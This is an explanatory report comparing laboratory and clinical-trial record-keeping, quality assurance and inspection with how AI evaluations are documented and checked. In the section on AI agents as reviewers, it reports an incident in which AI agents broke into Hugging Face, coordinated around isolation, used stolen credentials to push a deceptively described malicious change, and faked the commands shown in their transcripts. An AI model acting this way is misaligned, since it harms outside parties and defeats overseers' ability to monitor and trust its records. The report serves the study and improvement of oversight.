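Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019) replied to the critique in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"*. They worked for the manufacturers Corteva and Dow and for Charles River, a contract laboratory, and Hoberman had co-written the 2000 article. Their opponents weren't disinterested either, as Grandjean was an editor-in-chief of the journal that published the critique. Juberg and colleagues argued that the smaller cerebellums were an artifact. The laboratory had processed the brains from the control and high-dose groups first, and those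 from the other two groups 39 days later. The later brains had spent longer in preservative, which shrinks tissue. Starting with the control and top-dose animals was standard practice, as in a 90-day study, but it makes any effect of the delay look like an effect of the dose.

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, answered that a 39-day delay contradicted the study's description of its methods. They added that preservative isn't known to shrink the cerebellum selectively, and that no other brain region was smaller in the young pups at those doses. The cerebellum also hadn't shrunk in the middle-dose adult females, whose brains were documented as having spent longer in preservative. Theirs seems the stronger argument, but dated processing records for each brain would be better evidence than either side's reasoning, and neither side reproduced any in the exchange.

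Dates did help with another dispute. Mie and colleagues had objected to changes in the statistical plan, and Juberg and colleagues replied that EPA had suggested them. The critics then pointed to changes dated April 9, 1998, after the laboratory had finished its draft report. An outsider could notice this only because the laboratory had recorded when it changed the plan.

In the chlorpyrifos-methyl study, 40 of 80 possible measurements of cerebellum height were missing, and the report explained only 16 of those. Juberg and colleagues replied that pathologists deliberately leave out brain slices cut at the wrong place or angle, and do so without knowing which group an animal belongs to. That is a good reason to exclude a measurement, but Mie and colleagues found that the exclusions left three of the four groups of young pups with fewer than six measurements, which a recent OECD guideline generally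 considers too few. The report didn't mention this, and a reader could discover it only from the raw data.

In its 2000 review of the original study, EPA found harm at the middle dose in a different part of the brain and could not identify a safe dose, according to a later account by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EPA also called the laboratory's averaging across brain regions an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", but according to Mie and colleagues it apparently never asked the producer for a correction. The producer was still repeating the laboratory's conclusion in a 2015 application.

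The re-analysis had more effect in Europe. EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019) reports that experts from the agency and member states gave it particular attention at a meeting that April. All but one agreed that the lowest harmful dose in the study was 0.3 milligrams, the smallest the laboratory had tested. Spain, which prepared the initial assessment, had proposed that 1 milligram was safe for the pups. Partly because of the re-analysis, EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for approval. Studies of children raised similar concerns about effects on the brain, and doubts about whether chlorpyrifos damages DNA would have prevented EFSA from setting a safe limit even without this evidence.

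How much the original conclusion mattered is hard to say. According to *Improving the Risk Assessment of Pesticides through the Integration of Human Biomonitoring*, the EU set the insecticide's acceptable daily intake at 0.01 milligrams per kilogram in 2006 and experts later cut it to 0.001, both times because of its effect on an enzyme. So neither limit came from the brain study. More likely, the study's reassuring conclusion gave regulators one less reason to set the limit lower.

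Because the data survived, three academics could test a twenty-year-old conclusion without new experiments on rats, but outsiders got the data only through freedom of information requests. For the renewal of chlorpyrifos in the EU, the producer submitted 100 unpublished studies. Mie and colleagues thought these probably ran to tens of thousands of pages, and that the authorities may not have had the resources to review them in full. EFSA can ask a national authority to audit a study for GLP compliance, but that might not have helped, because such an audit compares the report with the raw data, and the critics' main complaint was that the laboratory had left out a calculation.

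### What an AI evaluator would need to keep

AI evaluators have no agreed list of records comparable to EPA's. The table below is a suggested list that pairs each item with the GLP record closest to it in function. In the table, the harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and collects its answers, and temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.

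| AI record | What to keep | Closest GLP record | What an outsider could check with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and dates of the runs; a copy of the model where possible | Batch number, purity analysis and reserve sample | Whether this is the model that customers use |
| Prompts | Full wording, including standing instructions and earlier drafts | Protocol and SOPs, with their amendments | Whether the wording helped or hindered the model |
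| Tools and surrounding code | Version of the harness, the tools available, and limits on time and cost | Equipment and maintenance records | Whether the model failed or the software did |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length of output, number of attempts | Dose, route and frequency | Whether a second evaluator used the same conditions |
| Grader version | Answer key and scoring code, or the grading model and its prompt | Pathologist's signed report and the tissue slides | Whether the grader marked correct answers wrong |
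| Transcripts | Every run, complete and dated | Signed and dated worksheets | What the model actually did |
| Excluded runs | Each crashed, repeated or discarded run, with the reason and who decided | Records of deviations and excluded measurements | Whether anyone dropped inconvenient results |

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 scoring 0.994 on MATH. MATH is a family of mathematics tests, so the name alone doesn't identify which test was used. The paper's system traces the score to a collection published by Artificial Analysis, then to the MATH-500 test, a subset called advanced math, and accuracy as the scoring rule.

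An outsider would have to go further to find out what the model did. If the score came from 500 problems with one attempt at each, the model got three wrong. Suppose the transcripts show one real mistake, one answer cut off at the maximum length, and one correct answer in a format the grader didn't recognize. The outsider could confirm the second explanation from the sampling settings and the third from the grader's code. The score should then be at least 498 out of 500, and perhaps 499 if the model would have finished the cut-off answer correctly. The outsider could also check the list of excluded runs to see whether there were really only 500 attempts. Two problems make little difference to a score this high, but the same faults could change a score by many points on a long, difficult test where models often reach the maximum length.

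GLP's definition of raw data concerns rebuilding a result, which is different from repeating the work. FDA also asks its own laboratories for records that would let another competent person repeat the work from the written description alone. For an AI evaluation, an outsider needs the transcripts to rebuild a score, and the prompts, code and settings to run the test again. A second run will often produce different answers even with identical settings, so the two scores should agree only to within chance error. Regrading the saved transcripts with the same scoring code, however, should give exactly the original score.

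### Models without a reserve sample

Many leading models are hosted, meaning the developer runs them on its own computers and evaluators send questions over the internet. The evaluator therefore has no copy to archive. If the developer withdraws the model, or changes it but keeps the same name, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

Even model names are unreliable. Reuel and colleagues note that the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. The first name doesn't specify a version, just as a drum labeled only with a chemical's name doesn't identify the batch.

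A developer could agree to preserve the exact version an evaluator tested and give access again on request for a fixed period. The evaluator would still have to trust that it was the same model. An independent party could help by recording a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. Open-weight models don't have this problem because anyone can download them. An archived copy of one is better than a reserve sample of a chemical because it doesn't decay and examining it doesn't use it up.

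The product on sale can also differ from the one tested, which is a problem in toxicology too. EFSA found that the toxicity studies of chlorpyrifos had not adequately covered most of the impurities in the product the three applicants sold, although it didn't expect these impurities to add to the hazard. An AI developer that keeps training a model after the evaluation creates a similar gap, and the effect of the extra training is harder to predict.

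Without a reserve sample, the transcripts may be the only evidence left of how a withdrawn model behaved, but they can be hard to share. A table of rat weights is harmless to publish, but a transcript in which a model breaks into a computer network or explains how to make a toxin may not be. If the test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and spoil the test. Some transcripts also contain a developer's trade secrets, and the contract between developer and evaluator may determine what the evaluator can publish.

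GLP doesn't require laboratories to publish their archives. Only authorized staff may enter them, and government inspectors can examine and copy the records. AI evaluators could reasonably do the same with hazardous transcripts. But the chlorpyrifos case suggests that this access is too narrow, because the people who did the re-analysis were neither laboratory staff nor inspectors. A sensible compromise would be to publish the settings and result of each run, and to let vetted researchers read the transcripts under supervision. If the questions are secret, the evaluator can publish results by question number.

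### Current proposals for documentation

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats documentation as one of four stages of an evaluation, alongside design, implementation and execution. It covers benchmarks of general-purpose AI (GPAI) and studies of whether such AI helps people perform a task, and draws on practice in fields such as psychology, economics and biology. The suggestions are meant to promote reproducibility and conclusions that are sound both within the test and beyond it. They are voluntary, but RAND wrote them partly for developers whose models pose systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, which has its own evaluation requirements for those models.

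Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, is both a proposal and a working system. It combines benchmark descriptions, data from evaluation runs and information about models into one public record, and shows which details are missing. The underlying framework comes from a review of 52 papers, and the team also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The framework covers an evaluation from its goals to later maintenance, but the online cards omit most decisions made before or during a run, such as pilot tests, because evaluators rarely publish them. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration and similar systems to record those decisions.

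They applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic details needed to run the test again. Most tests required only two such details, the temperature and the maximum output length. Agentic tests also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and the last two were always missing. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6 percent of the basic details on average and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark had 10.7 percent of the full documentation, or about 3 of the 28 fields.

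These figures cover only what evaluators publish. A developer may have every prompt and setting on file and still announce only the score, much as a toxicology laboratory may hold a complete archive behind a confidential report. The team also collected many results automatically from leaderboards and other repositories, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere. Of the 181 measurements that more than one organization reported, 94 had scores that differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold. Without the published settings, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators ran different tests or one of them made a mistake.

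Evaluation Cards gives no grades and sets no pass mark, so a developer that omits everything risks only embarrassment when readers see the empty record. GLP is stricter. EPA may refuse to rely on a study that broke the rules, and anyone who submits a study must include a signed statement that the study followed GLP, that it departed from GLP in ways the statement describes in detail, or that the submitter had no part in the study and doesn't know whether it followed GLP. AI evaluators could adopt a version of this statement without waiting for a regulator, by signing one page that states which of the seven records in the table exist, who holds each one and how long the holder will keep it.

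## Checking the work from inside: quality assurance units and trial monitors

A signed statement about a study's records is more credible if someone other than the signer has checked the records. Under GLP, a quality assurance unit inside the laboratory does this. In clinical trials, monitors do a similar job at each site.

### The quality assurance unit

FDA's rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires every testing laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. For any given study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it. Because this requirement applies to each study separately, a scientist can run one study and inspect another, which matters to small laboratories. Under both FDA's rule and EPA's parallel rule, in eCFR's *Quality assurance unit*, the unit's basic duty is to monitor each study and assure management that it follows the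 regulations.

Internationally, OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) also allows people who conduct studies to inspect those of another department, if the two departments have no link and the inspectors report directly to management. Nobody may inspect the work of their own boss or subordinate. Managers can't act as inspectors because they decide what resources each study gets. If quality assurance staff also calibrate equipment or maintain the standard operating procedures, somebody else has to inspect that work.

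A quality assurance unit is independent of the study but not of the company, because the same management employs the inspector and the study director and receives the inspector's reports. At Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an honest inspector would have reported to Joseph Calandra, who had softened a conclusion about cancer at Monsanto's request. The unit is much better at catching carelessness that management wants to fix than fraud that management has ordered, which is one reason governments also send their own inspectors.

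After checking the study plan, the unit carries out three kinds of inspection:

- A study-based inspection looks at work on one particular study. The inspector might watch technicians dose the rats and check that they have the current study plan and are following it.
- A facility-based inspection looks at what all the studies share, such as the rooms, staff training, computer systems and archive.
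- A process-based inspection looks at a routine procedure that the laboratory repeats in many studies, such as collecting blood samples.

Process-based inspections save a lot of time. If a laboratory takes blood in 60 studies a year, an inspector could watch the procedure six times instead of 60. But some studies will then have no inspection during their experiments, and OECD notes that some national authorities don't accept this. The inspector also has to make sure the work seen during the visit is typical, which is difficult when the technicians can see the inspector. OECD expects inspectors to attend in person and accepts video calls only in exceptional situations.

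A laboratory can decide what to inspect by considering how likely a mistake is, whether anyone would notice it, and how much damage it would do. A simple procedure that is new to the laboratory usually deserves an inspection in every study, while a complex one that has gone well for years may need very few. Better equipment can also reduce the need for inspections. If technicians identify blood samples by hand, a single mistake can assign one rat's results to another. A validated barcode reader makes this less likely, so the inspector can spend the time elsewhere.

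At the end of the study, the unit compares the final report with the raw data. When there is too much raw data to check in full, the laboratory can set a minimum sample. Its written procedure should then explain how inspectors choose the sample and what they do if they find an error. Inspectors also review the audit trail, especially changes staff made long after the original entry. They must not correct the data themselves.

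The unit then signs a statement for inclusion in the final report. OECD's principles require the statement to list the types and dates of the inspections, the phases inspected, and when the results went to management and the study director. The statement also confirms that the report reflects the raw data. If the statement for a 90-day study lists only a visit on day 3 to watch dosing and another on day 60 to watch weighing, a regulator can see that no independent person watched the dissections, and can ask why. An incomplete statement may lead a regulator to reject the study.

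Quality assurance staff check whether people followed the rules, study plan and SOPs, so their statement does not certify that the science is right. They don't approve deviations, and OECD makes the study director responsible for assessing how an inspector's findings affect the study's validity. A report can pass these checks and still omit an important calculation. Critics' main complaint about the chlorpyrifos study was an omission of this kind.

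### Monitors at trial sites

A clinical trial may have hundreds of sites, each under an investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial there. The investigator delegates much of the work, so the site keeps a delegation log listing each person's name, signature and tasks, with the dates they started and stopped. If a nurse signs the record of a consent discussion in March but the log doesn't authorize her to obtain consent until May, something went wrong, even if the patient understood everything.

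During a visit, the monitor checks such things as consent forms, drug supplies, side effects and whether the patients met the conditions for joining the trial. The monitor also does source data verification, which means comparing the data the site sent to the sponsor with the patients' original medical records. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure as 142 and writes it in the medical record, but a colleague types 124 into the trial database. A computer won't flag 124, since it is a normal value, but a monitor who opens the record will see the mistake.

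The monitor can't detect a mistake in the original record. If the nurse used a cuff that was too small and the true pressure was 130, the record and the database will both contain the same wrong number. Source data verification checks whether the site copied the data correctly, much as a quality assurance unit checks whether a report matches the raw data.

### How much monitoring catches

Trials used to rely heavily on checking every value in this way. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz et al., 2014) examined how often these checks led to corrections in 1,168 trials run by 53 sponsors. On average, sites or sponsors corrected 3.7 percent of all values after the site first entered them. Source data verification led to corrections of only 1.1 percent of all values, and the remaining corrections had other causes, such as automatic warnings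 about impossible values.

These figures came from TransCelerate, a consortium of drug companies that stood to save money by checking less. They also don't show how many errors the monitors missed, or how much the corrected ones mattered. Correcting a patient's date of death could change a trial's result, while correcting a height by a centimeter almost certainly wouldn't. Staff may also enter data more carefully because they expect a monitor to check it, and a count of corrections doesn't include the errors this prevents.

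A randomized comparison avoids some of these problems. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes ADAMON, a German study that randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to either extensive monitoring visits or a lighter program based on each trial's risks. Independent auditors later examined patients' files for major violations of good clinical practice. By this measure, the lighter program was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Sites with extensive monitoring had 2.1 times as many visits, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long at them.

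The Cochrane review *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (Klatte, Pauli-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) combined ADAMON with OPTIMON, a French study that made a similar comparison. Major or critical findings were 1.03 times as common with risk-based monitoring (95 percent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). If auditors found serious problems with 30 in every 100 patients under extensive monitoring, they would be expected to find them with about 31 under risk-based monitoring, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 40. The reviewers judged with moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring was not inferior, though the upper end of that range is still uncomfortably high. They also found low-certainty evidence that extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much.

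The same review covers a study of a narrower change, in which monitors verified only the most important data. Compared with verifying everything, this left additional errors in about 1.5 percent of the values and made more work for the data managers.

These studies suggest that monitors find much less on the second and third visits to a site than on the first, and that a sponsor with a fixed budget should probably check the important things at every site before checking everything at a few. They don't show that monitors are unnecessary, because none of them compared monitoring with no monitoring.

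### The move to risk-based monitoring

FDA encouraged sponsors to adopt risk-based monitoring in guidance from 2013. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards, added it to its GCP guideline, E6, in 2016. ICH adopted the next full revision, E6(R3), in January 2025, and it took effect in the EU that July.

Under E6(R3), sponsors should identify the factors critical to a trial's quality, meaning those that affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results, and concentrate on the risks to these factors. The sponsor then chooses the amount and type of monitoring to suit those risks. Monitors may visit a site or work remotely. They can check samples of the reported data against source records, but may need to change the sample's size or contents if earlier checks found problems. The sponsor should also set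 acceptable ranges in advance and, when a trial goes outside one, find out whether there is a systemic problem. Delegation logs should likewise be as detailed as the importance of the tasks requires.

E6(R3) also covers centralized monitoring, in which staff analyze the data from all the sites together. They might notice that one clinic reports no side effects, or that its blood pressure readings nearly always end in zero. Both patterns are hard to see in a single patient's file. Centralized monitoring can reduce the number of site visits or, in some trials, replace them.

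It is less clear that central data can identify which sites need a visit. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. They matched 42 sites flagged by central monitoring with 42 similar unflagged sites and sent monitors to all 84. The monitors found at least one major or critical problem at 88 percent of the flagged sites and 81 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap widened to 86 percent against 60 when the researchers excluded problems with asking patients to renew their consent. Even so, a sponsor that visited only the flagged sites would have missed serious problems in most of the others.

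### Sampling AI transcripts

The closest equivalent to a patient's record in an AI evaluation is a transcript, and one evaluation can easily produce thousands. It is easy to automate the check that the reported score matches the saved grades. It is much harder to check whether the grades are right, whether the tools worked, and whether the model did something unexpected, because somebody has to read the transcripts. The simplest approach is to read a random sample.

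Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of the runs. A random transcript is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, so a reader who always recognizes the fault and randomly picks *n* transcripts from a large collection will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the results.

| Share of runs with the fault | 30 transcripts | 100 transcripts | 300 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
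| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An evaluator who reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds nothing wrong has fairly good evidence against a fault that occurs in 5 percent of runs, but not against one that occurs in 1 percent. To have only a 5 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, an evaluator needs to read about 3/*p* transcripts, or some 30,000 for a fault in one run out of 10,000. Random reading therefore works well for finding common problems, such as a broken tool or a bad grader, but poorly for finding rare and dangerous behavior.

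An evaluator can do better than random sampling by using what is already known about where faults come from. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks with 50 runs each, and one task has a broken answer key. The fault affects 1 percent of all runs, so a random sample of 100 transcripts would miss it about 37 percent of the time. Reading one transcript from each task would always include an affected run. Process-based inspections follow similar reasoning, covering each routine procedure at least occasionally.

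Software can also provide an equivalent of centralized monitoring by scanning every transcript for warning signs, such as unusual length, repeated errors or attempts to open forbidden files. People can then read the transcripts it flags. But since monitors found serious problems at most of the unflagged clinical sites, an evaluator should also read a random sample of the transcripts the software passed. It would be sensible to write down both sample sizes before the evaluation, and how many more transcripts to read if the first batch contains a serious fault.

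### AI agents as reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they coordinated through an improvised message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the review method in unusual detail, including what went wrong with it.

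The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. So the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The review used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. This comes to about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered other analysis.

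Before relying on the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues had to check whether they had the right ones. They started with about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, they took random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its larger repeat of the test suggested that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. Reading the set more carefully would not have uncovered the rest. After the researchers told OpenAI about this limitation, it provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

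The researchers repeated the test with 100 random messages. An AI agent found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more, leaving one untraced. The researchers concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample only just supports that figure, because with one failure in 100, the share missing from the transcripts could plausibly be as high as about 4.7 percent. Other AI evaluators could use the method if they have a second record, such as a server log, to compare with the transcripts.

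The researchers ran twelve searches through all the transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. For each section of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers checked selected passages by hand, but they didn't have time to read all of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The report names searches whose results the team had little or no time to use, and a quality assurance statement gives the same kind of information.

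Wijk and colleagues describe several errors by the AI reviewers. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleadingly innocent description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

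Some of the transcripts were unreliable because a number of agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. An early search for deception missed all of these cases. A later search designed to find them turned up at least 96, or about 7 percent of the transcripts, but missed some that the researchers already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The researchers couldn't rule out more skillful tampering, which would have been harder to detect.

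The table above assumes a perfect reader, which is too optimistic. If a reviewer notices the fault only a fraction *s* of the time, the chance of missing it in *n* transcripts rises to (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. If the fault appears in 1 percent of runs and the reviewer notices it half the time, the chance of missing it after reading 300 transcripts is 22 percent instead of 5 percent, and the reviewer has to read about 600 to get back to 5 percent. Even this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random. If the reviewer excuses the same bad behavior every time, reading more transcripts won't help.

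Some of the reviewers also weren't independent, because they were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack. Under GLP, technicians can't inspect studies they worked on. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of a reviewer lying, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. It would be better to have a model from another developer do at least part of the reading, if the confidentiality agreement permits it, although different models may still share some blind spots.

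The researchers thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they also called a similar review without AI completely infeasible in the time they had. A large evaluation will therefore realistically need AI reviewers and a way to check them. An evaluator could hide transcripts with known faults among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find, much like a positive control in toxicology. If the reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the evaluator has a rough estimate of *s* for that kind of fault and can decide how many more transcripts to read. Some of the planted faults should look innocent, since an innocent-looking description misled the reviewers in the Hugging Face case.

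## Inspecting and licensing the laboratories

A quality assurance unit answers to the same management as the scientists it checks, so countries that rely on good laboratory practice (GLP) also send government inspectors. The inspectors' findings determine whether domestic regulators accept a laboratory's studies, and often whether foreign regulators do.

### What inspectors do on a visit

OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) describes two kinds of check. In a facility inspection, inspectors examine how the laboratory works in general, partly by interviewing key technical staff. In a study audit, they compare one study's report with its raw data and check whether the staff followed the study plan and the standard operating procedures. A routine visit includes both. A regulator who doubts a particular study can also request a special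 audit.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2004/9/EC* (2004), inspectors start their visit with a meeting. They explain what they plan to cover and ask for lists of current and completed studies, along with study plans, procedures and reports. They also ask about any non-GLP work in the same rooms, where a carelessly handled chemical from an exploratory study could contaminate the feed in a regulated one.

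Inspectors should have practical experience in the relevant sciences and no financial interest in the laboratory, the studies or the sponsors. An authority can hire outside experts as inspectors but remains responsible for the verdict. Inspectors don't normally enter a laboratory against its management's wishes, but the OECD expects each country to define inspectors' powers when entry is essential to protect public health.

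The OECD asks countries to publish either how often they inspect laboratories or how they decide when to inspect them. *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), from BfR, the federal institute that coordinates the German program, reports almost 2,000 inspections since August 1990 and 146 laboratories in the program today. That is about 55 inspections a year, or roughly one per laboratory every two and a half to three years if the number of laboratories has stayed about the same.

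After the visit, the inspector writes a report. Officials from seven countries met in Maryland in 1994 to agree on what such reports should contain, according to OECD (1995). If the inspector found only minor departures from GLP, the laboratory has to correct them, and the inspector may return to check. The authority can then issue a statement that the laboratory complies, giving the inspection date and the types of test the inspection covered.

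If a laboratory seriously departs from good laboratory practice, the authority can publish the faults, recommend that regulators reject a study, require a warning on particular reports, remove the laboratory from the program or go to court. Laboratories should be able to appeal. Inspection reports go only to regulators, the laboratory and sometimes the sponsor, unless confidential information is removed first.

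A statement of compliance covers a laboratory's general practice, but the inspector has audited only a few of its studies. Suppose a laboratory completes 150 studies between two visits and falsifies 10 of them. An inspector who audits 5 at random has about a 30 percent chance of picking at least one falsified study, and then has to recognize the falsification.

### Accepting studies from other countries

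Under the OECD's mutual acceptance of data agreement, a safety study from one participating country counts in the others. For a study to qualify, the laboratory must follow the OECD's test guidelines and GLP, and its country's inspection program must have passed an OECD evaluation.

Two or three inspectors from other countries carry out that evaluation. They visit the program, read its documents and watch a complete laboratory inspection, including the study audits. They then report to a working group of all the programs. According to OECD (2015), each program is normally evaluated every ten years.

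Countries outside the OECD can join in stages. A candidate first agrees to accept studies from the existing participants, although they don't have to accept its studies yet. During this stage it builds an inspection program, sends staff to training courses and observes evaluations elsewhere. Once its program passes evaluation, the others must accept its studies too. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full participants this way.

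Acceptance means only that a government can't ask the company to repeat a qualifying study. The government can still interpret the results differently, ask for further tests or ban the product. If a Brazilian laboratory finds slightly enlarged livers in rats, for example, a European regulator has to accept the liver weights but can disagree with the laboratory about whether the change is harmful.

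The obligation to accept a country's studies also depends on what that country inspects. If its program covers only industrial chemicals, other countries don't have to accept its pesticide studies. A laboratory in a country outside the system can't oblige other countries to accept its studies by inviting inspectors from a country inside it. When a study is spread over several countries, the main laboratory's inspectors may have no authority at the other sites. OECD (2000) gives guidance on how one country can ask another to inspect those sites.

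### How much mutual acceptance saves

The usual figure for the benefits is 309 million euros a year, from OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. It covers the OECD's whole chemical safety program, but most of it comes from not repeating tests. New pesticides account for about two thirds. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 of them a year, that testing each one costs 21.5 million euros, and that each goes on sale in 3.5 regions of the world on average. It also assumed that without the agreement, each region after the first would refuse 35 percent of the data, and companies would have to repeat those tests:

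11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 extra regions × 0.35 = €207 million

The same method gives savings of 61 million euros for new biocides (products such as disinfectants and wood preservatives). New industrial chemicals add 45 million, including some savings from computer models that replace tests. Smaller items bring the total to about 318 million euros, and the program costs governments and the OECD about 8 million to run.

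The 35 percent figure matters a great deal but is hard to check, because nobody can observe what would happen without the agreement. It comes from 2018 surveys of companies that benefit from the agreement. The OECD considers it conservative, reasoning that countries would probably refuse more of one another's data if they all used different methods. If they refused only 20 percent, the saving on pesticides would fall to about 118 million euros, but the agreement would still be well worth its cost.

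The OECD also estimates that the program spares 32,702 animals a year. The estimate covers only new industrial chemicals, so the true number is presumably higher. The OECD attributes about 9,900 of the 32,702 to computer models and comparisons with similar chemicals, and the remaining 22,800 to mutual acceptance. The figure for mutual acceptance may be too high. With the models and comparisons in use, companies test about 332 new chemicals a year on 76 animals each. If two further regions each made them repeat 30 percent of this testing, the companies would use some 15,000 more animals.

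### Frauds that inspection did not prevent

Inspection and mutual acceptance both rely on laboratories keeping mostly honest records. Since the rules took effect, several laboratories and contract research organizations (CROs) have falsified data or been credibly accused of it.

Craven Laboratories, in Austin, Texas, measured pesticide residues on crops. Its staff falsified notebook entries and manipulated instruments to produce the results they wanted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced an investigation in March 1991, and by February 1994 the owner and fourteen former employees had been found guilty. According to Monsanto, one of Craven's customers, the EPA investigated after a task force of pesticide companies noticed irregularities. It is unclear when the fraud began. By one count, regulators had approved at least 48 chemicals on the basis of Craven's false data.

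Prosecutors also charged the head of Craven's quality assurance unit. The unit's independence doesn't help if its head joins in the fraud. Craven's customers were better placed to notice the fraud because they knew their own chemicals well and could compare Craven's results with other data.

LPT, a contract laboratory in Hamburg, belonged to Germany's GLP program. In October 2019, animal welfare groups released footage that an undercover worker had filmed at one of its sites over several months. Former employees then told journalists that the laboratory had altered study results. The footage was strong evidence of how LPT treated its animals, but it couldn't show whether the numbers in a report were false. The former employees' accounts don't establish how many studies were affected or for how long. The allegations became public through the undercover worker and the former employees, not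 through a routine inspection.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that Semler Research Centre, a CRO in Bangalore, had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples in bioequivalence studies. In these studies, volunteers take a generic drug and the original at different times, and a laboratory compares the amounts that reach their blood. Because these are human trials, they come under good clinical practice (GCP) rather than GLP. If a generic drug produces blood levels that are too low, for instance, a dishonest laboratory can analyze a sample from someone who took the original drug and record it under the generic. The instrument's printout will be genuine, so checking the report against the raw data won't reveal the swap.

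In April 2016, FDA told drug companies that it would not accept Semler's studies and that the companies would have to repeat them elsewhere. It didn't try to separate the sound studies from the false ones. This was hard on companies whose studies were sound, but after systematic tampering nobody could easily have proved which studies to trust.

FDA's recent cases involve laboratories that test medical devices. In February 2024, the agency warned manufacturers that it was receiving more fabricated or copied data from outside laboratories. That September, it sent warning letters to Mid-Link Testing and an institute of Soochow University, two laboratories in China that had copied results from one study into others. In May 2025, it said it would reject all study data from both until they fixed the problems.

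Data copied from one study to another is obvious only when the two are compared. Suppose each rat's weight could be any of 20 equally likely values. The chance that ten rats in one study would match ten rats in another, in order, is about one in ten trillion. A regulator can notice such a match because it receives studies from many manufacturers, but an inspector who audits only one of the two studies would see a plausible set of weights.

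These are only the frauds that came to light, so they can't show what share of frauds the inspectors catch. But they suggest that inspectors need help from staff who can complain safely, customers who question odd results and regulators who compare data across studies. AI evaluators could make such comparisons easy by depositing their results in a common format. If two long transcripts attributed to different models matched word for word, the match would need an immediate explanation.

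### Laws on AI evaluators

American legislators have begun to write the AI equivalent of these inspection programs. Most of the new laws and bills concern independent verification organizations, which are expert bodies that a government licenses to check whether AI systems meet certain requirements. The table follows the survey of legislation to October 2026 in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models.

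| Measure | Who is licensed | By whom | Is testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted September 2026) | Verification organizations, which need the designation by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| California AB 1405 (enacted September 2026) | AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency | No, it only sets up a register |
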